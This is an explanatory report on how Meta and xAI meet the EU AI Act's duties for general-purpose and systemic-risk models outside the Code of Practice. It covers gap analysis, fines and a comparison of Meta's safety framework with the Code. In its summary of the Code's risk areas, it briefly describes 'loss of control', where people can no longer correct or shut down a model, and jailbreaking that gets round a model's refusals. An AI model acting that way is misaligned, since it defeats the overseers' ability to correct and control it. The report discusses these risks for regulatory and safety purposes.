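# How Meta and xAI comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models outside the Code of Practice

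## The AI Act's duties, the Code of Practice and who signed

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties phase in through 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots or tools that sort job applications. The duties are stricter for systems that could do more harm. A separate chapter sets duties for companies that develop the general-purpose models on which many of those products run. The European Commission supervises these companies through its AI Office.

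To help these developers comply, the Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, signed only one of the Code's three chapters. Both companies must still meet the same duties under the Act as other developers, and where they have not signed the Code, they must show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

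### Which models the Act covers

Under the legal definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", meaning it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other companies can build it into many different products. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but the law firm Steptoe reports that the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

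A smaller group, systemic-risk models, carries extra duties. Their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Systemic risks are those specific to such high-impact capabilities. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* also requires them to have a significant effect on the Union market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and to be able to spread at scale from the model to the products built on it.

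xAI had already reached this level before the duties began: in July 2025 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counted Grok 3 among the systemic-risk models, next to GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the extra duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might take in hundreds of models within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it or to give developers a quick way of contesting the presumption.

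### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every developer of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, lists four duties in its first paragraph. A developer must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give separate documents to companies that want to build the model into their own products, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for finding and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a template from the AI Office.

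The training-data summary is the only one of these documents that has to be public. The rest go to regulators or business customers, and confidentiality rules cover what the regulators receive. An outsider who finds no technical documentation for a Meta or xAI model therefore cannot conclude that none exists.

A developer is exempt from both documentation duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make it work), its architecture and information on its use. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

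Article 55 adds four duties for developers of systemic-risk models. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and this evaluation must include adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. They must track, document and report serious incidents, and they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* states that developers must also notify the Commission that they have such a model.

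These are broad terms. Article 55 does not list the risks to test for or set a level above which risk is unacceptable, and CSET observed that it is unclear in practice what it means to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Most of the Code is meant to supply this missing detail.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models or order a recall. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Grok 3 is one such model. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, and the National Law Review describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

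### The transparency and copyright chapters

Independent experts wrote the Code over nine months, in several rounds, with comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory that adheres to the Code has less administrative work and more legal certainty than a developer that proves compliance in other ways. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

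The Transparency chapter is short and centres on a Model Documentation Form, on which a signatory records the model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. The signatory completes the form before release, updates it and keeps it for at least ten years. The signatory gives the AI Office the current version on request and normally has 14 days to answer a company building on the model. Publication is encouraged but optional.

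In the Copyright chapter, signatories promise that their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, will not bypass paywalls and will skip sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. The crawlers must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states which pages automated visitors may read. Signatories also promise to take technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, forbid infringing uses in their terms of service, and name a contact for complaints from rights holders. Keeping these promises does not guarantee that a company has complied with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

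The Future of Life Institute says the Code's Transparency chapter covers the two documentation duties and its Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Neither chapter covers the public training-data summary. Signatories and non-signatories use the same official template for the summary, so it is one of the few places where a reader can compare Meta and xAI with signatories on equal terms.

### The Safety and Security chapter

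The longest chapter is relevant only to developers of systemic-risk models, and it is the one xAI signed. A signatory begins by writing a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from all its models. The framework sets out when the company will run evaluations during development, how it decides that a risk is acceptable, what protections it would add as risk rises, and who in the company is responsible. It also includes forecasts of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The signatory sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework. At least once a year after releasing a model, the signatory must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it.

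Every signatory has to examine four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, where a model makes such attacks easier or more destructive;
- loss of control, where people can no longer correct a model or shut it down;
- cyber offence, where a model enables advanced attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, where a model persuades or deceives whole populations or decision-makers.

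The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk it finds, it gathers background information, runs state-of-the-art evaluations, works out how the harm might come about, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a word such as "moderate".

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the signatory sorts models into risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For cyber offence, a lower tier might cover models that help novices use known attack tools, and a higher one models that break into well-defended networks unaided. The signatory then adds a safety margin, because an evaluation may miss some of what a model can do. It proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable both individually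 and together. If not, it must withhold or restrict the model, strengthen the protections and assess it again.

The developer, though, sets the tiers and decides how much risk it will accept. CSET argues that the value of the procedure lies in fixing the criteria in advance, so that a company cannot loosen them when a release is close. That is somewhat too strong, because a signatory may revise its framework at any time as long as it records what changed and why. Still, the AI Office would see the revision soon afterwards.

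The protections must hold up against people who try to defeat them, for example by jailbreaking (writing prompts that get round a model's refusals). The signatory also sets a security goal by stating which attackers, including outsiders and its own staff, it intends to keep away from its models. The security commitment ends when the signatory publishes the model's weights, because they can then no longer be stolen. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

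A signatory must pass on any reports by independent evaluators who helped test the model before release, or explain why it was entitled to do without such evaluators. After release, it must give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safety measures, and the written reasoning the model produces before answering. The company may not train on their tests or retaliate against evaluators who keep to the rules. It can ordinarily delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed is exempt from this access requirement.

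The signatory records all of this in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time it releases a model. In the report, it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that the AI Office can form its own view. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding by the time of release. The signatory normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

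Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

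Some of the Code's commitments are still open to interpretation, even for signatories. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission study dated 28 October 2026, still treated its interpretation as unsettled 15 months after the Code appeared. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, a limit that CSET criticised because it leaves outsiders little to examine. The AI Office may therefore hold a much fuller account of a Grok model than xAI has published.

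### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Meta objected to the Code while it was still a draft. Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reports that in February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code would impose "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements". Google's Kent Walker called the same draft a "step in the wrong direction", but Google later signed the Code.

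Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, that it would not sign. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," Kaplan wrote. He complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and predicted that this over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". He names no particular measure in the passages quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. In a longer extract on TipRanks, he cites a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Bosch and Siemens, that called on the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

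xAI took a different position on 31 July. It declared that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. Of the rest, it said that the other parts contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach", according to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Its complaint took in the AI Act as well as the Code. Leaving two chapters unsigned could only deal with half of that, because the transparency and copyright duties are in the Act.

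On 1 August the Commission published its first list, with 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). It listed 28 full signatories on 17 April 2026 and 21 on 9 September 2026, after eight small organisations dropped off and one, AI Studio Delta, joined. No large developer left. Meta appears on neither 2026 list. xAI's entry is the same on both and states that the company must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means", the Act's phrase for proof that does not rest on a code or an official standard. No change for either company had come to light by the end of November 2026, except that xAI now calls itself SpaceXAI, as Sina's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026) notes.

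xAI is therefore inside the Code for systemic risk and outside it for transparency and copyright. Meta is outside it for everything.

| Duty | Article | Chapter of the Code | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model | 53(1)(a) and (b) | Transparency | Not signed | Not signed |
| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | Copyright | Not signed | Not signed |
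| Public training-data summary | 53(1)(d) | None; official template | Applies in full | Applies in full |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 55(1) | Safety and Security | Signed | Not signed |

Signing also gives a company a place on a task force led by the AI Office, where signatories coordinate on guidance and technical developments. The task force first met at the end of January 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*. Meta is not part of it, but the European Commission names Meta among the signatories of a separate code on marking AI-generated content. That code supports a different set of duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026.

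## What the law asks of a developer that does not rely on the Code

Two short paragraphs of the AI Act cover proof of compliance. Article 53(4) applies to the duties of all developers of general-purpose models, and Article 55(2) applies to the extra duties for systemic-risk models. They are worded almost identically, so the same rules of proof apply to xAI's copyright policy and Meta's safety testing.

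### The three routes

Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A developer that complies with a harmonised standard gains "the presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. Developers that do neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Article 55(2) follows the same pattern.

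The third sentence is loosely drafted. It requires other means of proof from developers who do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. Taken literally, this would include every signatory until a standard exists, which would leave the first sentence with no purpose. The sensible reading is that it covers only developers who do neither. The Commission reads it that way in practice, since it demands such proof only from developers that stayed out of the Code or one of its chapters.

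No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. *When Guidance Becomes Overreach*, an April 2025 Verfassungsblog article by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, described the standards bodies' discussions on such models as early and mostly informal. interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* says the code exists because detailed standards can take years to write. In July 2026 the EU was still postponing its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards for those systems were late, and nothing suggests that standards for general-purpose models are further along.

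That leaves two usable routes, the Code and alternative means. As worded, Article 53(4) lets developers rely on a code only until a standard is published. Signatories would then have to adopt the standard or show compliance by alternative means, as Meta must do now.

The Commission assessed the Code once for all signatories, but it has to assess alternative means separately for each developer. The Act gives no test for "adequate", no form for the submission and no deadline. Article 53(4) also doesn't require the Commission to issue a decision, so a developer could submit its material and not find out whether its means are adequate. It can't ask a national authority for a ruling either, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties, as the Future of Life Institute explains.

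### Whether the Code gives a presumption of conformity

The second sentences of Articles 53(4) and 55(2) give a presumption of conformity only to developers that comply with harmonised standards. The regulator has to treat those developers as compliant until it can show otherwise. The first sentences let developers "rely on" codes of practice "to demonstrate compliance", so a signatory that follows the Code offers the Commission evidence, which the Commission may still find insufficient. Ebers cited the second sentences when he wrote that compliance with the Code would bring a presumption of conformity once the Commission had adopted the Code, but those sentences do not mention codes.

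Ebers's argument was stronger in April 2025 than it would be today. Article 56(6) then allowed the Commission to pass an implementing act (a binding measure that puts a law into practice) to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union", in the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. "General validity" was arguably close to a presumption, although the Act never equated the two. On 1 August 2025, however, the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

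Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and states that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital is not binding, but it explains how Parliament and the member states understood the articles they were amending, and this one agrees with the articles' plain wording. The Code's own objectives, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, had already stated that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) likewise told clients that the Code is not a "safe harbour".

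The legal difference between signatories and non-signatories is smaller than some commentary suggests, since both have to persuade the Commission with evidence. The Commission has already accepted the Code's list of measures, so a signatory mainly has to show that it carries them out. A non-signatory has to show that it carries out its own measures and also convince the Commission that they are enough.

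### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus left Articles 53, 55 and 101 unchanged but replaced Article 56(6). Previously, the AI Office and the AI Board together assessed whether a code covered the duties. The Commission now does this, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes its assessment. The Omnibus also removed the power to approve a code by implementing act, because the legislature reasoned that a code has too little legal effect to need such a formal act.

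After the change, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved code of practice", although the Act no longer contains a procedure for approving one. Recital 41 says that developers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. This rules out a literal reading under which no code would count any more and even OpenAI and Google would have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. The recital's citation of Article 54(2), which concerns developers' authorised representatives, must be a mistake for Article 55(2).

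For Meta and xAI the amendment changed nothing of substance.

### What the Commission expects from non-signatories

In its questions and answers on signing the Code, the European Commission says that developers outside the Code "will have to report the measures they have implemented to the AI Office". It also expects them to explain how those measures satisfy the Act, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares their measures with the Code's.

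Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act require a developer to "demonstrate" its means of compliance, but the Act does not mention an unprompted report or a gap analysis. The FAQ gives the Commission's view of what a demonstration involves, and Meta could choose a different form without breaking the law. Ignoring the matter would be risky, though, because the AI Office can follow up with a binding request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can then require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

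The Commission says it may send non-signatories more requests, throughout a model's lifecycle, for information and for access to the model to run its own evaluations, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The AI Office will also typically want more detail, including on changes made to a model after release. This could become an ongoing burden for a company that updates its models often.

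The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and will give them "increased trust" because of their openness. It has also promised some patience with signatories who need time to carry out all the commitments, but has since softened that promise. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) quotes an earlier version of the Commission's FAQ, in which the AI Office would not consider such signatories to have broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In the version online in June 2026, the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider the commitments broken, and the sentence about not reproaching signatories is gone.

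Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* summarises a warning from lawyers at William Fry about a two-tier system that shields signatories and exposes everyone else to immediate legal risk. The warning overstated the difference in the first year, because the Commission could not fine anyone before August 2026. It fits the period since then somewhat better, although signatories have only a promise of good faith, which falls well short of immunity. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in drafting the Code's safety chapter, expects compliance to take more work for non-signatories. Its *GPAI Code of Practice* says they must rely on gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation, among other things. The Commission mentions only the gap analysis, and only as an example.

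A company can also sign only some of the Code's chapters. Opting out of a chapter means "losing the benefits of facilitating the demonstration of compliance in that respect", so xAI can use the Code to help show compliance on systemic risk, but not on documentation or copyright. It was at first unclear whether the Act allows this combination. Article 56(7) lets developers without systemic-risk models leave out the safety part, whereas xAI signed only that part. In July 2025, Gil Gasiola doubted that the Commission would let companies pick and choose, but pointed out that a refusal would be hard to reconcile with the Code being voluntary. The Commission has since listed xAI as a signatory of that one chapter, which settles the question in practice, though not in law.

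Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the FAQ lists no conditions for doing so. If xAI withdrew, it would still have to meet every duty in Article 55 and prove compliance by its own means, as Meta does. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and the Commission says it will invite signatories to sign any updated text. This suggests that a signature covers only the version the company signed, so it may lose its effect after an update even if the company never withdraws.

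The Commission has also published separate guidelines for developers. RPC's *AI regulation* says they cover when a model counts as general-purpose, who counts as its provider, which exemptions apply and what developers can expect from enforcement. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the guidelines are not binding but calls them "a de facto standard for compliance", because they signal how the authorities intend to apply the law. They are most useful to a company that is unsure whether the duties apply to it. Most of the official detail on how to fulfil those duties is in the Code, so even a company that refused to sign it has good reason to study it closely.

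### One row of a gap analysis

Suppose a developer has a systemic-risk model and tests it thoroughly, but only with its own staff. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. According to ALLAI, a signatory can do without them if the model is "similarly safe" to one already on the market or if no suitable evaluator is available. Neither exception applies to this developer. Its entry on this point might look like this:

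| Question | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| What does the Act require? | Article 55(1)(a): evaluation with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including documented adversarial testing |
| What does the Code add? | Independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| What does the developer do? | A team of employees tests each model before release |
| Where is the gap? | Nobody independent of the company tests the model |
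| What does the developer do instead? | The testers report to the board, fix their test plan in advance and give the AI Office their protocols and raw results |
| Why is the duty still met? | The Act requires good evaluation and does not say who must carry it out |
| What remains weak? | The testers still work for the company that wants to release the model |

The legal test is whether the developer meets Article 55, so a list of differences from the Code is not enough to judge compliance. Article 55(1)(a), as reproduced by RGPD, sets a standard for the quality of the evaluation and does not mention outside evaluators. Recital 114 of the Act mentions independent external testing, but alongside internal testing and only "as appropriate".

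The developer also has to consider why the Code asks for outside evaluators. They may have skills the company lacks, such as judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen, and they have no stake in the release. The developer can hire specialists to supply the skills, but independence is much harder to replace because employees depend on the managers who want to release the model. Reporting to the board and fixing the test plan in advance reduce the pressure on employees but don't remove it. If the developer also gives the AI Office the raw results, the Office can check the company's conclusions itself.

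This position is at least arguable on the text of the Act. Whether the Commission would accept it would depend largely on whether outside testing has become so common among leading developers that an evaluation without it no longer reflects the state of the art. If it has, a developer that omits it may fall short of the Act itself, regardless of the Code. The AI Office seems interested in the subject, since Mondaq reports that the first requests for information it sent after gaining its powers covered independent external evaluations.

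A gap analysis uses the Code as its baseline, so it will not reveal a duty in the Act that the Code covers badly. A developer could match the Code completely and still not comply with the Act, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, even for a signatory.

### How Article 101 treats commitments and sets fines

A developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million limit is the higher one only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

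Meta is far above that line. Its revenue for 2025 was roughly $200 billion, so the ceiling would be:

0.03 × $200 billion = $6 billion

If the Commission decided a case in 2027, it would use the revenue for 2026 instead. The result is the maximum fine and is a poor guide to the likely one. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must then weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate.

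The Commission can fine a developer for infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information, answering one incorrectly or incompletely, refusing access to a model for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. It cannot fine a developer for refusing to sign the Code. However, a non-signatory is likely to receive more requests for information, which add legal risk as well as administrative work because a poor answer to any of them could itself lead to a fine.

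The Commission must take into account commitments that a developer made in a code of practice when it sets the amount of a fine. Article 101 does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. Most readers assume they lower it, and press reports in 2025 said signatories should expect smaller fines. That is the natural reading for a company that kept most of its commitments. A company that signed a commitment and then knowingly ignored it might receive a larger fine, since the signature would show that it understood what the Commission expected.

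Meta has made no commitments under the Code, but it could still earn the same consideration when the Commission sets a fine. Article 101 gives equal standing to commitments under Article 93(3), which a developer of a systemic-risk model can offer the Commission during an enforcement procedure to reduce a risk. Meta could therefore make binding commitments late in the process, over a specific problem, without joining the Code.

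Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction to review it and may cancel, reduce or increase it. If Meta and the Commission disagreed about what Article 55 requires, the Court could make the final decision.

### Meta's claim that the Code exceeds the Act

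Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act came without a detailed legal argument in the passages that the press quoted. Ebers supplies one, though he did not write on Meta's behalf and his target was the third draft, about three months before the final text. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A code of practice may clarify the Act's duties but may not add new ones.
2. The Code contains measures that the Act does not require.
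3. Although signing is voluntary, the Code will in practice shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act.
4. Developers therefore come under pressure to follow rules that the EU legislature never adopted.

Ebers relied on EU constitutional law for his claim that a code may not add duties. As he understood it, the Commission planned to adopt the Code through an implementing act. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that such acts may neither amend nor supplement the law they implement. An implementing act that approved new duties would therefore have exceeded the Commission's powers. He also objected to the drafting process, which involved nearly 1,000 stakeholders and, in his view, lacked the procedural rules that govern European standards.

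This was the strongest part of the case in April 2025, but it is now much weaker. Since the Omnibus, the Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act. A voluntary document with no presumption attached cannot amend the Act, and EU law does not stop companies from promising more than it requires.

Ebers gave three examples of duties he said the draft had added. It required developers to have outside evaluators assess systemic-risk models before release. It also required them to make reasonable efforts to find out whether protected material that others had collected came from a crawler that respected robots.txt. Finally, developers had to reduce the risk that products built on their models would repeatedly generate infringing content, and prohibit such uses in their terms. Ebers found none of these duties in the Act, and in his view the EU's copyright directive does not make model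 developers responsible for infringements by others.

The final Code kept two of the three in some form: the requirement for outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the measures on infringing outputs and terms of use. Gil Gasiola calls the evaluator requirement controversial. His summary of the final copyright chapter does not mention the third, the check on other people's crawlers.

Whether the surviving measures really add to the Act depends largely on how one reads its vague terms. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) argue in *The AI Act's GPAI Code* that ambiguities in the text leave the AI Office substantial discretion, and that different readings could significantly change what developers must do. Gil Gasiola welcomes the Code because it could clarify duties that suffer from "considerable vagueness". On this view, a measure does not exceed the Act merely because the Act does not spell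 it out. For example, the Act leaves open what a state-of-the-art evaluation involves, and this could plausibly include outside testing.

The reply is weaker for copyright. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with copyright law, which can reasonably be read to cover a model that itself reproduces protected works. A clause prohibiting customers from infringing copyright is harder to derive from the article, because it concerns the customers' conduct. Requiring such a clause may be the best remaining example of overreach, though it is also among the cheapest measures in the Code to carry out. xAI rejected the chapter containing this requirement as overreach but signed the one containing the disputed rule on outside evaluators.

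The argument is stronger on the Code's practical influence. The Commission invites non-signatories to compare their measures with the Code in a gap analysis, and Gil Gasiola expected the Code to serve as a regulatory benchmark even if not every company adopted it. A company that does not sign still has to explain why it does not follow measures that may exceed the law. But explaining is less of a burden than adopting the measures, and the Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example of how to show compliance.

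The Commission's opinion of August 2025 assessed, under Article 56(6), whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It does not show whether the Code goes beyond those duties, since a code could cover all of them and also contain much more.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions on General-Purpose AI Models Nears* (2025). But a measure can be burdensome and still be required by the Act. ALLAI, by contrast, finds the Code too weak. It objects that developers may set their own risk tiers and decide which systemic risks are acceptable, and it too says that this goes beyond the Act's objectives. ALLAI also says that the Code largely formalises what companies such as Anthropic,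 OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. If so, Meta's competitors were able to follow much of the safety chapter before they were asked to sign the Code.

Meta's other complaint, about legal uncertainty, is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign. The Code is long and in places open to interpretation, but a company can learn from it what the Commission will accept. A company that relies on alternative adequate means has no list of measures to follow and no test of adequacy, so Meta now has more freedom in how it complies but less certainty about whether it does.

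### What follows if the claim is right

If Meta is right that some of the Code's measures exceed the Act, a developer outside the Code may lawfully omit those measures, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require only means that are adequate for the Act's duties. In the gap analysis above, the developer would then need to argue that Article 55(1)(a) does not require outside evaluators and prove that its in-house tests reflect the state of the art, instead of finding a substitute for those evaluators.

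A developer outside the Code could comply with the Act while doing less than the Code requires, even if Meta is wrong that the Code goes beyond the Act. When the Commission found the Code adequate, it accepted the Code as one sufficient way to show compliance, but did not find that every measure in it was necessary. A quite different set of measures might also be adequate, and might be shorter or cheaper. Meta's claim therefore matters less to a non-signatory's legal position than Meta's emphasis on it suggests.

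The claim of overreach also has to hold for each measure separately. If the rule on outside evaluators went too far, that wouldn't show that the measures on incident reporting or cybersecurity did too, and Article 55 itself requires both. A company that dismissed the whole safety chapter as overreach would still have to meet all four of that article's duties. It would also run the legal risk of being wrong, because the Commission judges adequacy first and the Court would rule only if a dispute reached it.

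If ALLAI is right that the Code requires too little on some points, a developer cannot assume that the Act requires no more than the Code. Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not show which of its measures Meta considers unnecessary. Meta's own safety framework is the best public evidence on that.

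## Meta's safety framework measured against the Code

Meta's safety framework is the fullest public account of how the company plans to handle severe risks from its models. The current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, came out in April 2026 and runs to 44 pages. It has much the same purpose as the frameworks that signatories write under the Code, so it can be used for the gap analysis that the Commission suggests. The comparison below is an outside analysis of that kind, not one by Meta or the Commission. Meta may have given the AI Office its own gap analysis, but it is not known to have published one.

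The framework does not mention the AI Act, the Code or any other EU law. It refers only to "evolving regulatory requirements" and "relevant authorities". The announcement, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), attributes the update to the growing capability of Meta's models and does not mention EU law either. Meta does not appear to have published a later version.

One clause nevertheless follows the Code almost word for word. Meta promises to update the framework when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been "materially undermined", or at least every twelve months, "whichever is sooner". All three phrases also appear in the rule on framework reviews in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under both texts, the review also covers whether the framework will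 still be adequate over the next 12 months. Meta's drafters almost certainly worked from the Code or from something based on it. One candidate is the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public-domain template drawn mainly from the Code by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Other additions may draw more on California's law on frontier AI developers.

### The items compared

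In the table, "matching" means that Meta makes substantially the same commitment as a signatory. "Partly matching" means that Meta makes part of the commitment or keeps discretion that the Code does not allow. "Missing" means that the framework contains no such commitment, or only a fragment of it. The marks apply to Meta's published text, and Meta's practice may be better or worse.

| Item | The Code | Meta's framework | Mark |
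|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Models from 10^26 operations, or with greater capability in a listed risk area | Partly matching |
| Chemical and biological risk | Always assessed | A full risk area | Matching |
| Radiological and nuclear risk | Always assessed | "Emerging", with no tests | Missing |
| Cyber offence | Always assessed | A full risk area | Matching |
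| Loss of control | Always assessed | A risk area, with some scenarios left for research | Partly matching |
| Harmful manipulation | Always assessed | Not a risk area; large-scale fraud comes under cyber | Missing |
| Other systemic risks | A structured search across health, safety, rights and society | Only risks that meet four criteria | Partly matching |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, based on capability, at least one not yet reached | Three thresholds, with example test scores | Matching |
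| Safety margin | Required | Worst-case testing, but no stated margin | Partly matching |
| Forecasts of higher risk tiers | Required | None | Missing |
| Decision to proceed | Only if risks are acceptable | Only if safeguards bring risk down to moderate or lower | Matching |
| Responsibility inside the company | Oversight, management, monitoring and assurance | Two senior officers, an internal review team and general board oversight | Partly matching |
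| Outside evaluators | Before and after release, with exceptions | "Where appropriate" | Partly matching |
| Security | A stated goal that specifies the attackers | Stronger controls as risk rises, with no such goal | Partly matching |
| Serious incidents | Reports to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | Reports "as appropriate" | Partly matching |
| Risk from internal use | Assessed throughout a model's life | Assessed regularly, with summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | Matching |
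| Report on each model | To the AI Office by release, then normally every six months | Published around release, then updated after material changes | Partly matching |
| Framework review | Yearly, or sooner if needed | Yearly, or sooner if needed | Matching |
| Unredacted framework for the AI Office | Within five business days | No commitment | Missing |

These items differ in legal importance. The Act does not mention forecasts of higher risk tiers, so Meta may well be able to omit them. But the Act does require incident reports, so Meta's vague promise about them is a more serious weakness.

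### Which models the framework covers

Meta applies the framework to "Frontier AI", its name for highly capable general-purpose models that meet either a compute or a capability criterion. A model meets the compute criterion if it is trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. It meets the capability criterion if it is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or than the most advanced models, in one of the framework's risk areas. It also meets this criterion if it is likely to equal a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.

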